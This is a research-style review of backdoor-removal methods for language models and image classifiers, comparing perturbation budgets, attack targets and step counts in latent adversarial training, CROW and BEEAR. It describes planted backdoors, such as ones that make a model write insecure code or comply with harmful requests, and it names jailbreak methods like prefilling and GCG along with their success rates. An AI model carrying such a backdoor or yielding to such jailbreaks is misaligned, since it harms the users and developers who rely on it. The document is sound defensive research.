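If the perturbations at different layers all pointed in the same direction, these budgets would allow total shifts of 8, 24 and 0.05 units. These totals still can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, because the models' activations differ in size and the attacks cover different numbers of tokens.

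Some methods also define ε differently. In CROW, which penalises inconsistency between layers, Min and colleagues change every number in a token's embedding by exactly ε, up or down. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, ε = 0.1 gives each token a perturbation of Euclidean length 6.4 (0.1 × √4,096), which is more than a Euclidean budget of 6.0 permits.

### Small and large budgets in image classifiers

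The clearest published evidence that perturbation size can determine whether a backdoor survives comes from image classifiers. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers from scratch on poisoned sets of small photographs. During training, an attacker perturbed the pixels, and a budget limited how much each pixel could change.

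For a backdoor triggered by a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard, the attack success rate rose to 100% as the perturbation budget grew to 12/255, while accuracy on clean images fell to about 80%. At 16/255, the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%, compared with about 95% for a classifier trained without any defence. Earlier research had found that adversarial training strengthens backdoors. Gao and colleagues call that finding incomplete because that research did not consider the effect of the budget.

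The toy example doesn't fully explain this pattern. The squares of a checkerboard probably differ by far more than 16 brightness levels, so even the largest budget could not draw or erase the trigger. The rise more likely occurs because small perturbations disrupt the subtle features of ordinary photographs but leave the checkerboard intact, which makes it a more reliable clue to the label. The sudden drop at 16/255 is harder to explain, but the classifier was getting worse at its ordinary task by then and may also have become worse at learning the trigger.

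Removing another backdoor took a much smaller perturbation budget. Its trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, so each pixel changed only a little. A budget of 4/255 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 87.2%. The right budget therefore depended on the trigger, which a developer usually doesn't know.

The kind of perturbation mattered as well as its size. Gao and colleagues also tried an attacker that shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their brightness. At the smallest budget they tested, this cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate to 3.0% and kept clean accuracy at 84.2%, a much better result than changing brightness at 16/255. But it only reduced the Hello Kitty trigger's success rate to about 80%.

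In a further test, combining shifted pixels with brightness changes of up to 2/255 worked on all seven backdoors. The backdoors' average success rate fell to 2.4%, and clean accuracy averaged 81.6%, about 13 points lower than without a defence.

Random perturbations removed backdoors much less effectively than optimised ones at similar clean accuracy. They left backdoor success rates of 45% for the checkerboard and 57% for the Hello Kitty picture, compared with 3.0% and 4.6% for the best-suited attackers. This supports using a gradient search, though the evidence comes from perturbations in pixel space.

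### Training on poisoned data and repairing a finished model

Gao and colleagues' classifiers were learning the backdoor during the adversarial training. Each pass through the data trained them on more images that paired the trigger with the poisoner's chosen label, so the training reinforced the backdoor while the perturbations made other features less reliable. A small perturbation budget could be enough to make the classifiers rely more on the trigger than on those features.

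LAT starts with a trained model that already has the backdoor and uses data without the trigger. The loss never rewards the model for responding to the trigger, so the explanation for the rise in Gao and colleagues' experiments doesn't apply to LAT. The entrenchment that Casper and colleagues saw in some of their runs must have another cause.

Gao and colleagues changed pixels and limited the change to each one separately, while LAT changes activations and usually limits the length of the whole perturbation. A classifier trained from scratch under strong perturbations may also never learn its ordinary task well, whereas a finished model only has to keep what it has learned. A value such as 16/255 therefore can't be converted into a budget for LAT. The experiment still gives a reason to test a wide range of budgets, because someone who had stopped at 12/255 would have concluded that larger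 perturbations only make the checkerboard backdoor worse.

### Changing the shape of the budget

A Euclidean budget allows the same amount of movement in every direction, even though activations naturally vary much more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues therefore tested a normalised budget. If σ_j is the standard deviation of neuron j's activation across the current batch, the attacker changes that neuron as follows:

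$$f_j(x)\ \rightarrow\ f_j(x)+\sigma_j\,\delta_j,\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Suppose ε is 1 and two neurons have standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Under the ordinary budget, the attacker can move either neuron by up to 1. Under the normalised budget, it can move the first by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 3. Casper and colleagues also set a minimum so that the attacker could still slightly move neurons that hardly vary.

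They found no clear difference between the two budgets in the image classifier, the text classifier or Llama-2, and they pooled the results in their main comparisons. However, they compared whole sets of checkpoints from runs with several values of ε. This comparison could miss the effect of normalising the budget if normalising mostly acts like changing ε.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried a more thorough correction called whitening, which also accounts for neurons that vary together. They used it when training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They ran the model on text from the books and on rewritten versions without the distinctive details, then found the directions in which its activations varied most. They limited the size of the perturbation in coordinates rescaled so that the activations varied equally in every direction. In the original coordinates, this allowed larger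 perturbations in the directions that varied more.

The tests measured how much knowledge of the books the model revealed, so lower scores mean better forgetting. Forgetting was weaker with whitened LAT than with ordinary LAT. After the model was given a summary of the series, it scored 0.119 with whitening and 0.039 without. After a short passage from the first book, it scored 0.083 with whitening and 0.028 without.

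Sheshadri and colleagues say that whitening reduced the loss of general ability, which is true only relative to each version's own baseline. Ordinary LAT lowered the score on the MMLU exam from 0.456 to 0.439, while whitened LAT raised it from 0.432 to 0.440, so the final scores are almost the same. The whitened runs also trained low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), unlike the runs in the main Harry Potter experiment. This could account for some of the difference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the budget's shape.

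Scaling the budget to natural variation is also risky for backdoors, because the removal data doesn't contain the trigger and the activations may hardly vary in the direction associated with it. In the toy example, suppose the standard deviation along u is only 0.1 on ordinary prompts. A whitened attack would then need ε = 20 to move 2 units along u, and the same budget would allow a shift of 60 units in a direction with a standard deviation of 3. Whitening could therefore make the backdoor harder to reach while making irrelevant states easier to reach. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't have this problem when they tried to make a model forget Harry Potter, because they had examples of the text to be forgotten.

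### A budget large enough to prevent unlearning

Too large a budget can also stop the training from achieving its main purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the activations at a chosen layer. When they moved the attack from just before that layer to two layers before it, they had to reduce ε because the attack otherwise prevented the model from unlearning.

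They give no figures or explanation for this, but the extra layer may have enlarged the perturbation. If each layer makes a perturbation 50% longer, a perturbation of length 1 grows to 1.5 after one layer and 2.25 after two. To have the same effect on the chosen layer, the earlier attack would need a budget a third smaller. Real layers can also shrink a perturbation or change its direction, so the correct adjustment is hard to work out in advance.

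Something similar could happen in backdoor removal, despite the different loss. If layers 4 and 28 have the same budget, the attack at layer 4 could be much stronger, because its perturbation is larger relative to the activations there and has more layers in which to grow. It could also be weaker, if the intervening layers damp the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues' published results don't show which happens.

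### Budget sweeps on backdoored language models

No published experiment appears to vary only LAT's perturbation budget and report how well each value removes a backdoor from a language model. Casper and colleagues tested several budgets for each method but combined the results in their frontiers, so readers can't tell which budget worked best.

Min and colleagues' test of CROW comes closest to testing the effect of perturbation size. They planted a backdoor that made CodeLlama-7B, a code-writing model, insert a line printing "pwned" into its programs, and ran CROW with five values of ε. The backdoor's success rate was 0.87% with ε = 0.1 and zero with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Helpfulness scores stayed between 3.83 and 3.95 out of 10 for the values they reported. They recommend 0.1 and describe the method as relatively insensitive to ε.

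The sweep reveals little because this backdoor was too easy to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples without any perturbation cut its success rate from 63.4% to 3.1%, so adding the perturbation could lower it by only about three more percentage points. Unlike LAT, CROW perturbs the embeddings in a single step, and it does so to make the activations change abruptly between layers, regardless of the model's answer. A range of ε that works for that purpose may not work when the perturbation has to elicit a hidden behaviour.

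In Min and colleagues' experiments, the weight on the consistency loss had a larger effect than ε. With ε fixed at 0.1, raising the weight from 0.5 to 7 lowered the success rate from 4.35% to zero. Raising it to 11 reduced helpfulness to 3.23. In LAT, the balance between the loss under attack and the benign loss could matter similarly, so a budget that seems too large with one balance might be acceptable with another.

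A backdoor that is harder to remove would show much more clearly how sensitive removal is to the size of the perturbation. One of Min and colleagues' copies of Llama-2-7B refused ordinary requests that contained a trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data raised this backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 98.5%, and CROW with its original settings still left it at 19.6%. Min and colleagues got it below 3% by increasing the weight on the consistency loss, and didn't report trying other values of ε. An experiment could vary ε on a backdoor like this one while keeping the layer, target and number of attack steps fixed.

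## Whether the attack must aim at the unwanted behaviour

The budget limits how far an attack may move the activations, and a target sets the direction. BEEAR and Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted attacks, while Casper and colleagues use untargeted ones. A targeted attack can use its whole budget on the behaviour that the developer wants to remove, but the developer must be able to describe that behaviour. If the developer can't, an untargeted attack is still possible, though it may use its budget on unrelated failures.

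### The easiest way to make a model fail

Suppose a model picks one of several options, and each option's score is w_k · h, where h is the final activations and w_k is a fixed vector for option k. If p_k is the probability of option k and y is the right answer, an untargeted attack follows the gradient

$$\nabla_h(-\log p_y)=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,(w_k-w_y)$$

Each term points from the right answer towards a wrong one and is weighted by the probability the model already gives that wrong answer. If the model gives 90% to the right answer, 9.9% to a common mistake and 0.1% to the planted behaviour, the first step of an untargeted attack weights the common mistake 99 times as heavily as the planted behaviour. A targeted attack moves towards the planted behaviour however unlikely it is at the start.

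This formula covers only a perturbation just before the output. When the attack perturbs an earlier layer, later layers can amplify some changes far more than others. Planting a backdoor may create a direction in which a small change has a large effect, and an untargeted attack could then trigger the backdoor without being aimed at it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the planted behaviour is the easiest failure for the attack to cause.

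### The two kinds of attack compared on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks directly, but on jailbreaks, not backdoors. They trained Llama-3-8B-instruct to refuse harmful requests while attackers perturbed its embeddings and four of its layers. With r for a harmful answer and c for a refusal, the targeted attacker minimised

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

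The first term favours the harmful answer and the second works against the refusal, as in DPO-LAT. In the untargeted runs, the attack aimed only to prevent the refusal, which is equivalent to dropping the first term. The targeted and untargeted runs used the same amount of compute.

The researchers then tried six ways of getting harmful answers. The simplest was to ask directly. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) search for a string of tokens to add to the request. The last attack combined GCG with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs for each method.

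| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training only | With untargeted attacks | With targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe untargeted LAT as comparable to or slightly worse than targeted LAT in most cases, and much worse against prefilling and GCG attacks. This slightly understates the difference, because PAIR attacks also succeeded three times as often after untargeted training, a difference well beyond the variation between runs.

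The untargeted runs did worse against prefilling and GCG than even refusal training with no attacker. One possible reason is that only part of the training step has much effect. The step is meant to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, but if the perturbation has already reduced the output to gibberish, the harmful answer is unlikely anyway, and training against it barely changes the weights. The model would then learn to begin a refusal when perturbed, but not to break off a harmful answer that has already begun. A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the harmful answer itself, so it would exploit that gap. This explanation fits the prefilling result best, and nobody has tested it.

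Targeted training lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam from 63.8% to 61.3%, while untargeted training lowered it only to 63.6%. The other two measures of general performance, conversation quality and compliance with harmless requests, barely differed.

GPT-4o judged which jailbreaks had succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it reported may have been false. The 31-point gap on prefilling is probably too large to be explained by GPT-4o's errors, but the smaller gaps are less certain.

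The comparison could understate or overstate how well untargeted attacks help remove backdoors. It could understate this because the model had no planted behaviour for the attacker to find, and the attacker might do better on a model that has one. It could overstate it because the attacker's prompts were harmful requests, on which the obvious alternative to refusing is complying. The training step also probably still used the harmful answers as examples of what to avoid, since the researchers describe a change only to the attacker. A developer who knew nothing about the failure would have neither these prompts nor these examples.

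### Classifiers in which the backdoor is the easiest failure

The best evidence that an attack doesn't need a target comes from image classifiers. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, changed the pixels of images to make classifiers mislabel them, without specifying which wrong label to produce. A clean classifier with ten labels spread the altered images evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 11% each. A backdoored classifier gave more than 40% of them the label the poisoner had chosen, whichever label that was. The poisoner's label also dominated with other kinds of trigger and on other image datasets.

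The altered images resembled triggered ones inside the network too. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between the two in the activations just before the final layer. For four of the backdoors, this distance was 29% to 67% smaller when the altered images came from attacking the backdoored classifier rather than a clean one. They suggest that poisoning leaves the network with neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that an attack meant only to change the label tends to activate them.

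They also proved a related result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of the perturbation's length that lies along the trigger. When the classifier separates clean images by a very wide margin, that minimum approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx 0.38$$

Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the theorem guarantees less. A share of 0.38 allows an angle of up to 67 degrees between the two. That share is still far above chance, since a random perturbation of a small photograph with 3,072 numbers would typically have a share of about 0.02.

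If an untargeted attack reproduces the trigger's effect, training on the examples it produces works much like training on triggered images with correct labels. Mu and colleagues remove backdoors this way. They alter clean images with the untargeted attack, train the classifier to label the altered images correctly, and then train it on the unaltered images.

The results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 labels, are the most informative because ordinary fine-tuning often failed to remove backdoors there. After fine-tuning, a backdoor triggered by a small patch still worked on 99% of triggered images, and one triggered by slightly warping the image still worked on 77%. The untargeted method reduced these rates to 1.7% and 5.3% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. However, Mu and colleagues adjusted the attack's settings separately for each backdoor, which a developer couldn't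 do without knowing the backdoor.

Untargeted training also worked when the planted behaviour had no single target. In one version of the patch backdoor, the trigger shifted every image's label to the next one in the list, so an attack aimed at one label would have covered only a tenth of the backdoor. Untargeted training cut the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 0.6%, while fine-tuning cut it to 3.7%.

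These findings suggest another explanation for why untargeted LAT did well against patches in Casper and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. The attack may have led the model to output the planted labels, not just wrong labels in general. Counting the labels that the model gave the perturbed images would show whether it did.

### Why text may be different

A ten-label classifier can give only nine wrong answers for any image, and one of them is the planted label. A chat model can replace a good answer with any other text, so an untargeted attack can cause many more failures besides the backdoor. The backdoor may also be weaker. Mu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while each of Casper and colleagues' language-model backdoors came from 25 examples out of 20,000. A backdoor planted with so few examples probably changes the network less and is less likely to be the easiest failure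 for an attack to cause.

Some planted responses also differ too little from good ones for an untargeted attack to find them. Suppose a secure program has 200 tokens, and the insecure version that a backdoor produces differs in four of them. Setting off the backdoor might lower the probability of the four secure tokens to 1% and leave the rest near 100%. A token with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so the average loss over the program is 4 × 4.6 / 200, or about 0.09. A perturbation that turns the output into gibberish, lowering the probability of every token to 1%, gives an average loss of 4.6, so the attacker gains 50 times as much from it as from setting off the backdoor.

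A backdoor that turns a refusal into a harmful answer changes nearly every token, so gibberish has much less of an advantage over it.

The main evidence on untargeted LAT in a backdoored language model is Casper and colleagues' Llama-2 experiment, which had opposite results on two datasets. A more direct test would repeat the count from the image experiments by attacking a backdoored chat model without a target and recording how often the planted behaviour appears. No published experiment appears to include this count. Without it, the image results are too weak a basis for expecting untargeted attacks to work on text, though they justify trying them.

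### How exact the target has to be

A target can be useful without matching the planted behaviour. In the earlier toy example, a backdoor switched on when the activations moved 2 units along a direction u. If the attack moves a distance ε towards its target, and the target's direction makes an angle φ with u, the backdoor switches on when

$$\epsilon\cos\varphi\ \ge\ 2$$

Raising the budget from 2.5 to 4 increases the tolerable error φ from 37 to 60 degrees, so a larger budget can make up for a vaguer target. If the target is unrelated to the backdoor, φ is probably close to 90 degrees and no reasonable budget will help.

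The recipes for chat models suggest that even quite rough targets can work. DPO-LAT used public examples of harmful answers and BEEAR used the single word "Sure", and both greatly weakened backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A model's internal state when it is about to comply is probably similar across many requests and wordings, so aiming the attack at any text that requires compliance will push that state in roughly the right direction.

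Sheshadri and colleagues' other experiments also used inexact targets. For jailbreaks, the attacker aimed at harmful answers from Zephyr-7B-Beta, which was not one of the models being trained. When they made Llama-2 forget Harry Potter, the attacker aimed at the original English text, but LAT also helped on questions in Spanish, where it lowered the score for familiarity with the books from 0.038 to 0.012. In the experiment on dangerous biology, the attacker aimed at passages from documents, while the test used multiple-choice questions. With one of the two unlearning methods, adding LAT lowered the score from 37% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

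Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT can help even when a developer does not know exactly what the failure is. The results support this for changes of wording, language and format. But none of the experiments targeted one kind of misbehaviour and tested another, since the target and the test always involved the same underlying knowledge or the same tendency to comply.

### When the target is wrong

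Suppose a model writes subtly insecure code when a trigger is present, but its developer suspects a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The developer runs DPO-LAT with pairs of harmless and harmful chat responses. The attack finds perturbations that suppress refusals, and the model learns to refuse despite them.

The planted behaviour never appears in this process, because none of the prompts asks for a program. Even if a perturbation happened to reproduce the trigger's signal, the model would not be writing code, so it could not insert a flaw. The developer then sees a real improvement in safety on harmful requests and could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

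An untargeted attack on the same prompts would also miss the insecure code. Casper and colleagues rely on the fact that any failure displaces good behaviour, but a failure does so only on prompts where it can occur, so the developer still has to guess which prompts to use.

If the developer adds coding requests with secure answers, an untargeted attack can in principle reach the backdoor, but it still raises the loss more by making the model produce gibberish. Pairing each secure program with an insecure version removes most of that advantage, because the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two programs' scores. If the programs share 196 of their 200 tokens, making the shared tokens less likely lowers both scores by about the same amount and barely changes the loss. To raise it, the attack has to make the four insecure tokens more likely relative to the secure ones. A target is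 therefore most useful when the planted behaviour is subtle, but a developer is also least likely to guess subtle behaviour.

BEEAR's success against a code backdoor does not show whether the method works when the developer guesses the wrong behaviour, because its examples of insecure code came from the same dataset as the backdoor. A developer who expected one kind of security flaw when the backdoor inserted another would be partly right. The defence might still work if the model represents both flaws as bad code in general, or it might teach the model to avoid only the flaw in the examples.

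A badly wrong target could still help if models represent many kinds of misbehaviour in a similar way. Anthropic's probe gives some reason to think they do, because a direction taken from a question about being helpful identified prompts that would lead to insecure code. But the probe showed hardly any signal on non-coding questions, so prompts from the wrong domain might give the attack no signal to use.

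### Trying every possible target

For a classifier, a developer can avoid guessing by trying every label. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* describes a way to find the poisoned one. For each label k, the method computes the smallest single perturbation s_k that moves every image in a small clean set to that label. The perturbation acts just before the final layer, where the activations of image i are h_i, so the problem is

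$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

The constraints require label k to score at least as high as every other label on every image. Because the final layer is linear, a standard solver can find the exact minimum without gradient steps or a chosen budget.

Planting a backdoor tends to move the boundary of the poisoner's label closer to ordinary images, so this label should need an unusually small perturbation. The method compares the lengths after standardising them:

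$$z_k=\frac{\|s_k\|_2-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths over all labels. A label whose z falls below a threshold counts as poisoned.

The researchers tested six types of backdoor on each of three image collections, with 10, 43 and 200 labels. The method found the poisoned label in all 18 cases. With ten labels, where the lowest possible z is −3, the poisoned label had a z between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other label fell below −0.55. The lowest value in a clean classifier was −1.48.

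On the ten-label dataset, training against the poisoned label's perturbation cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. SAU, a competing defence, reduced the success rate to 1.1%, with clean accuracy of 90.0%.

The search still needs a threshold that suits the data. The researchers used −2.0 for the two smaller collections and −3.5 for the largest. On the largest, a clean classifier's lowest value was −2.45, which would have caused a false alarm at −2.0. The experiments covered only backdoors with one target label. If a trigger moves each image to the next label, as in one of Mu and colleagues' tests, every label is a target, so any one of them may not stand out.

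Open-ended text has no list of labels to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token openings, and many different openings can express the same behaviour. The researchers prove that a suitable perturbation exists when, among other conditions, the number of labels minus one is smaller than the number of activations before the final layer. The method has this guarantee for images, but even a search over single tokens would lose it, because Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 activations per token at that point.

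A developer could instead make a short list of suspected behaviours, such as harmful answers, insecure code and sudden changes of language, and measure how large a perturbation is needed to produce each one. But these sizes would differ even in a clean model, because agreeing to a request is easier to provoke than reciting a rare sentence. The developer would need to compare each size with that for the same behaviour in a similar clean model, and would still miss any backdoor whose behaviour was not on the list.

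## How many attack steps to take

Even with a suitable layer, budget and target, an attack can stop before it reaches the backdoor if it takes too few steps or the steps are too short.

Papers on LAT often use the word "steps" for several different counts. The 1,024 steps in Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor runs were training steps, or updates to the model's weights. If the attacker took ten attack steps before each training step, the run would contain 10,240 attack steps. A developer can also train against one perturbation several times before computing a new one. BEEAR's algorithm has a separate symbol for each number. K attack steps produce a perturbation, Q training steps use it, and the cycle repeats for some number of epochs.

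In the experiment on forgetting Harry Potter, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on 100 batches "for 4 steps each". These are probably training steps, not attack steps, because the runs without an attacker used the same number. Someone who took them for attack steps would run a much weaker or stronger attack than the one in the experiment.

### How far an attack can reach

If no step is longer than α, then after K steps the perturbation satisfies

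$$\|\delta_K-\delta_0\|_2\le K\alpha$$

where δ₀ is its starting point. Projection back into the budget never makes a step longer, so the limit holds with or without it. Four steps of 0.5 move the activations at most 2 units, even if the budget allows 10.

In the earlier toy example, a backdoor switched on when the activations moved 2 units along a direction u. Four steps of 0.5, starting from zero, move the activations that far only if every step points exactly along u. If every step points 30 degrees away from u, the activations move only 1.73 units along u and the backdoor stays off. Starting from a random perturbation, as Casper and colleagues do, hardly helps, because it barely moves the activations along u.

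Programs also define the length of a step differently, so it is hard to judge an attack's strength from its step count alone. BEEAR multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, so its steps shrink wherever the loss is nearly flat. That could matter for a dormant backdoor, which may barely affect the loss until the perturbation is close to setting it off. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used only the sign of the gradient, so each step moved every number in a token's embedding up or down by the same amount. For Llama-2-7B that amount was 0.0001, which gives a step of length 0.0064 per token (0.0001 × √4,096). The paper used ten steps for every model, but its main method used an amount ten times larger for two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-mini.

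### Stopping too early and going too far

An attack that ends before it triggers the backdoor still raises the loss, for example by making the model slightly prefer a worse answer. The model learns to resist that change, so the loss under attack falls. A developer would see the same downward loss curve as in a successful run, even though the planted behaviour never appeared in training.

Taking more steps makes this less likely, but the attack can also find the backdoor and then move away from it. Suppose the perturbation triggers the planted behaviour at step 8 but has reduced the output to gibberish by step 40, where the loss is higher. The training step uses only the final perturbation, so the model trains against the gibberish instead of the backdoor. Limiting the perturbation's size doesn't rule this out, because an attack that reaches the edge of the permitted region can keep moving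 along it towards states that no prompt produces.

BEEAR is more exposed to this problem because it has no budget. Zeng and colleagues make K large enough for the perturbation to converge. But their attack loss keeps improving as refusals become less likely, so the search won't necessarily stop at the state that a real trigger would produce. The converged perturbations helped remove eight backdoors, but a shorter search might have worked as well or better.

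There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the strongest attack always gives the best training step. Mądry and colleagues argued that the gradient at the worst perturbation shows how to change the weights to make the model more robust. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a counterexample in which following that gradient raises the worst-case loss, however small the training step. This can happen when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose two of them each raise the loss to 3, and the attack returns only the first. The training step might lower the loss under the first to 2.8 but raise it under the second to 3.1. The worst-case loss would then rise from 3 to 3.1, although a different change to the weights might have lowered the loss under both.

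The counterexample suggests a risk in reusing a perturbation for many training steps, because the model could keep improving against that perturbation while becoming more vulnerable to another. It doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Some methods for image classifiers avoid long gaps between attack steps and training steps by using one backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, so the model also trains on perturbations from the middle of the search.

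### What the three recipes used

None of the three papers gives a number of attack steps that another developer could copy for backdoor removal. Zeng and colleagues describe K only as sufficiently large. Sheshadri and colleagues name PGD as their search method but give neither the number nor the length of the attack steps, and the same is true of Casper and colleagues. All three teams have released code, and anyone repeating the experiments would have to take these settings from it.

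The papers give more detail about the length of training than about the number of attack steps, but longer training doesn't mean more thorough attacks. A run with 1,024 training steps, each preceded by one short attack step, could miss a backdoor that a run with 50 training steps and a long search would find.

The recipes also differ in how much each search has to accomplish. Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for every example, so if the search stops early on one prompt, the search on the next prompt can't continue from it. A shared perturbation could carry over from one epoch to the next, which would spread the search over the whole run. BEEAR restarts its shared perturbation from zero each epoch, so it needs enough steps to find the perturbation again every time.

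### What attack steps cost

Each attack step needs a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues provide a simple way to count the total. In each batch, a harmful example costs two pairs of passes in the training step, one to make the refusal more likely and one to make the harmful answer less likely. A benign example costs one pair. Each attack step adds one more pair for every harmful example. With a harmful examples, b benign ones and K attack steps, the cost relative to the same training without an attacker is

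$$\frac{b+2a+aK}{b+2a}=1+\frac{aK}{b+2a}$$

The same attack can therefore multiply the compute needed for training by very different amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten attack steps in two methods. One had 8 harmful and 54 benign examples in each batch, so the attack multiplied training compute by about 2.1. The other had 64 harmful examples and no benign ones, and the attack multiplied training compute by 6.

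Sheshadri and colleagues counted compute this way in their jailbreak experiments, and reported that refusal training took 9 times as much compute with an attacker as without one. The ratio was the same whether the attacker perturbed only the embeddings or four deeper layers as well. This makes sense because a single backward pass produces the gradient at every layer it passes through, so perturbing more layers doesn't require more passes.

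This figure doesn't establish how many attack steps Sheshadri and colleagues used on backdoors, because it comes from jailbreak training and is consistent with several values of K, the number of attack steps. If we ignore the benign data, the formula becomes 1 + K/2, which equals 9 when K is 16. With one benign example for every harmful one, K would have to be 24. If each attack step needs two pairs of passes, because the attacker both promotes the harmful answer and suppresses the refusal, 8 steps would give the same figure without benign data. Sheshadri and colleagues don't say which of these is right.

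The number of passes is also only a rough guide to time. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, a defence that searches for attack strings made of real tokens and trains the model to refuse despite them. LAT used over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. This is probably partly because almost all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes and are easier to run in parallel. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for R2D2 to attack one example, and 10 of each for their own method.

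Saving compute is a weak reason to use very few attack steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, because none of the LAT recipes needed much compute in absolute terms. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT training runs took less than 12 hours on one GPU. BEEAR removed a backdoor in about six minutes on a server with eight GPUs, even though it ran every search to convergence. Saving compute would matter more for a model a hundred times larger, or for a developer who wanted to try many combinations of settings.

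### Training with a single attack step

A one-step attack takes the least compute. Xhonneux and colleagues tested one by training Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, to refuse harmful requests while an attacker perturbed its embeddings. They set the step's length equal to the budget, so the attack could still reach the edge of the permitted region. The table shows the effects on the GCG jailbreak and the MMLU exam.

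| Training | GCG success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| No attacker | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| One attack step | 7.5% | 36.4% |
| Ten attack steps | 17.5% | 37.5% |

The model trained without an attacker remained almost as vulnerable as before, so the perturbations caused the improvement. Training with one attack step worked at least as well against GCG as training with ten. The gap was only four of the 40 requests tested, which could easily be due to chance. One-step training lowered scores slightly more than ten-step training on MMLU and two other tests of general knowledge. Xhonneux and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it used only one jailbreak, GCG.

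This result may not carry over to backdoors. A chat model's tendency to comply with requests is probably easy to trigger, so the gradient at the unperturbed prompt already points roughly towards compliance. A backdoor may have little effect on that first gradient. Suppose the gradient has a component of 0.6 along the backdoor's direction u and 0.8 along an unrelated direction, and the activations must move 2 units along u to trigger the backdoor. One step of length 2.5 moves them only 1.5 units along u. Five steps of 0.5 cover the same distance but can change direction. If the first two follow the original gradient, and the backdoor's influence then becomes strong enough to turn the other three straight along u, the activations move 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 units along u, which is enough to trigger the backdoor.

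CROW removed several backdoors from language models with a one-step attack, which is some evidence that a single step can help. But that attack doesn't need to find the planted behaviour.

### Sudden collapse in image classifiers

Image classifiers trained with single-step attacks at first become more resistant to both single-step and multi-step attacks. Sometimes their accuracy under multi-step attacks then falls to nearly zero within a short stretch of training, though they still withstand the single-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

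Training with a single long step can fail because it penalises only the point where that step lands. The weights can change so that the loss is low at that point but high at points closer to the original image. An attack with several shorter steps finds the closer points that the single step skips. Similarly, a backdoor in a language model could survive at a distance of 2 units if every perturbation in training had a length of 2.5.

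*Reliably Fast Adversarial Training via Latent Adversarial Perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) describes earlier single-step methods as unreliable because their performance depends on the optimisation settings. Park and Lee instead perturb an image classifier's activations, still in a single step. Single-step LAT may therefore be more stable than single-step training on inputs, though they worked on image classifiers, not backdoored language models.

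GCG, a long search, rarely succeeded against Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step model, so the model showed no sign of collapse. However, GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, and a model with misleading gradients could resist it without being robust. They checked for this problem in their ten-step models by removing the limit on the attacker's budget. The attack then succeeded on all of them, which suggests that their gradients still led to harmful answers. The same check on the one-step model would have made its result more convincing.

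### An experiment that would vary the attack steps

None of the three teams that published the recipes reports how backdoor removal changes with the number of attack steps. The smallest useful experiment could start with Sheshadri and colleagues' released code and two models from the backdoor competition. "CalatheaOrnata" is a good choice because training without an attacker completely failed to remove its backdoor, and "ILoveAppleJuice" is a good choice because DPO-LAT only partly removed its backdoor.

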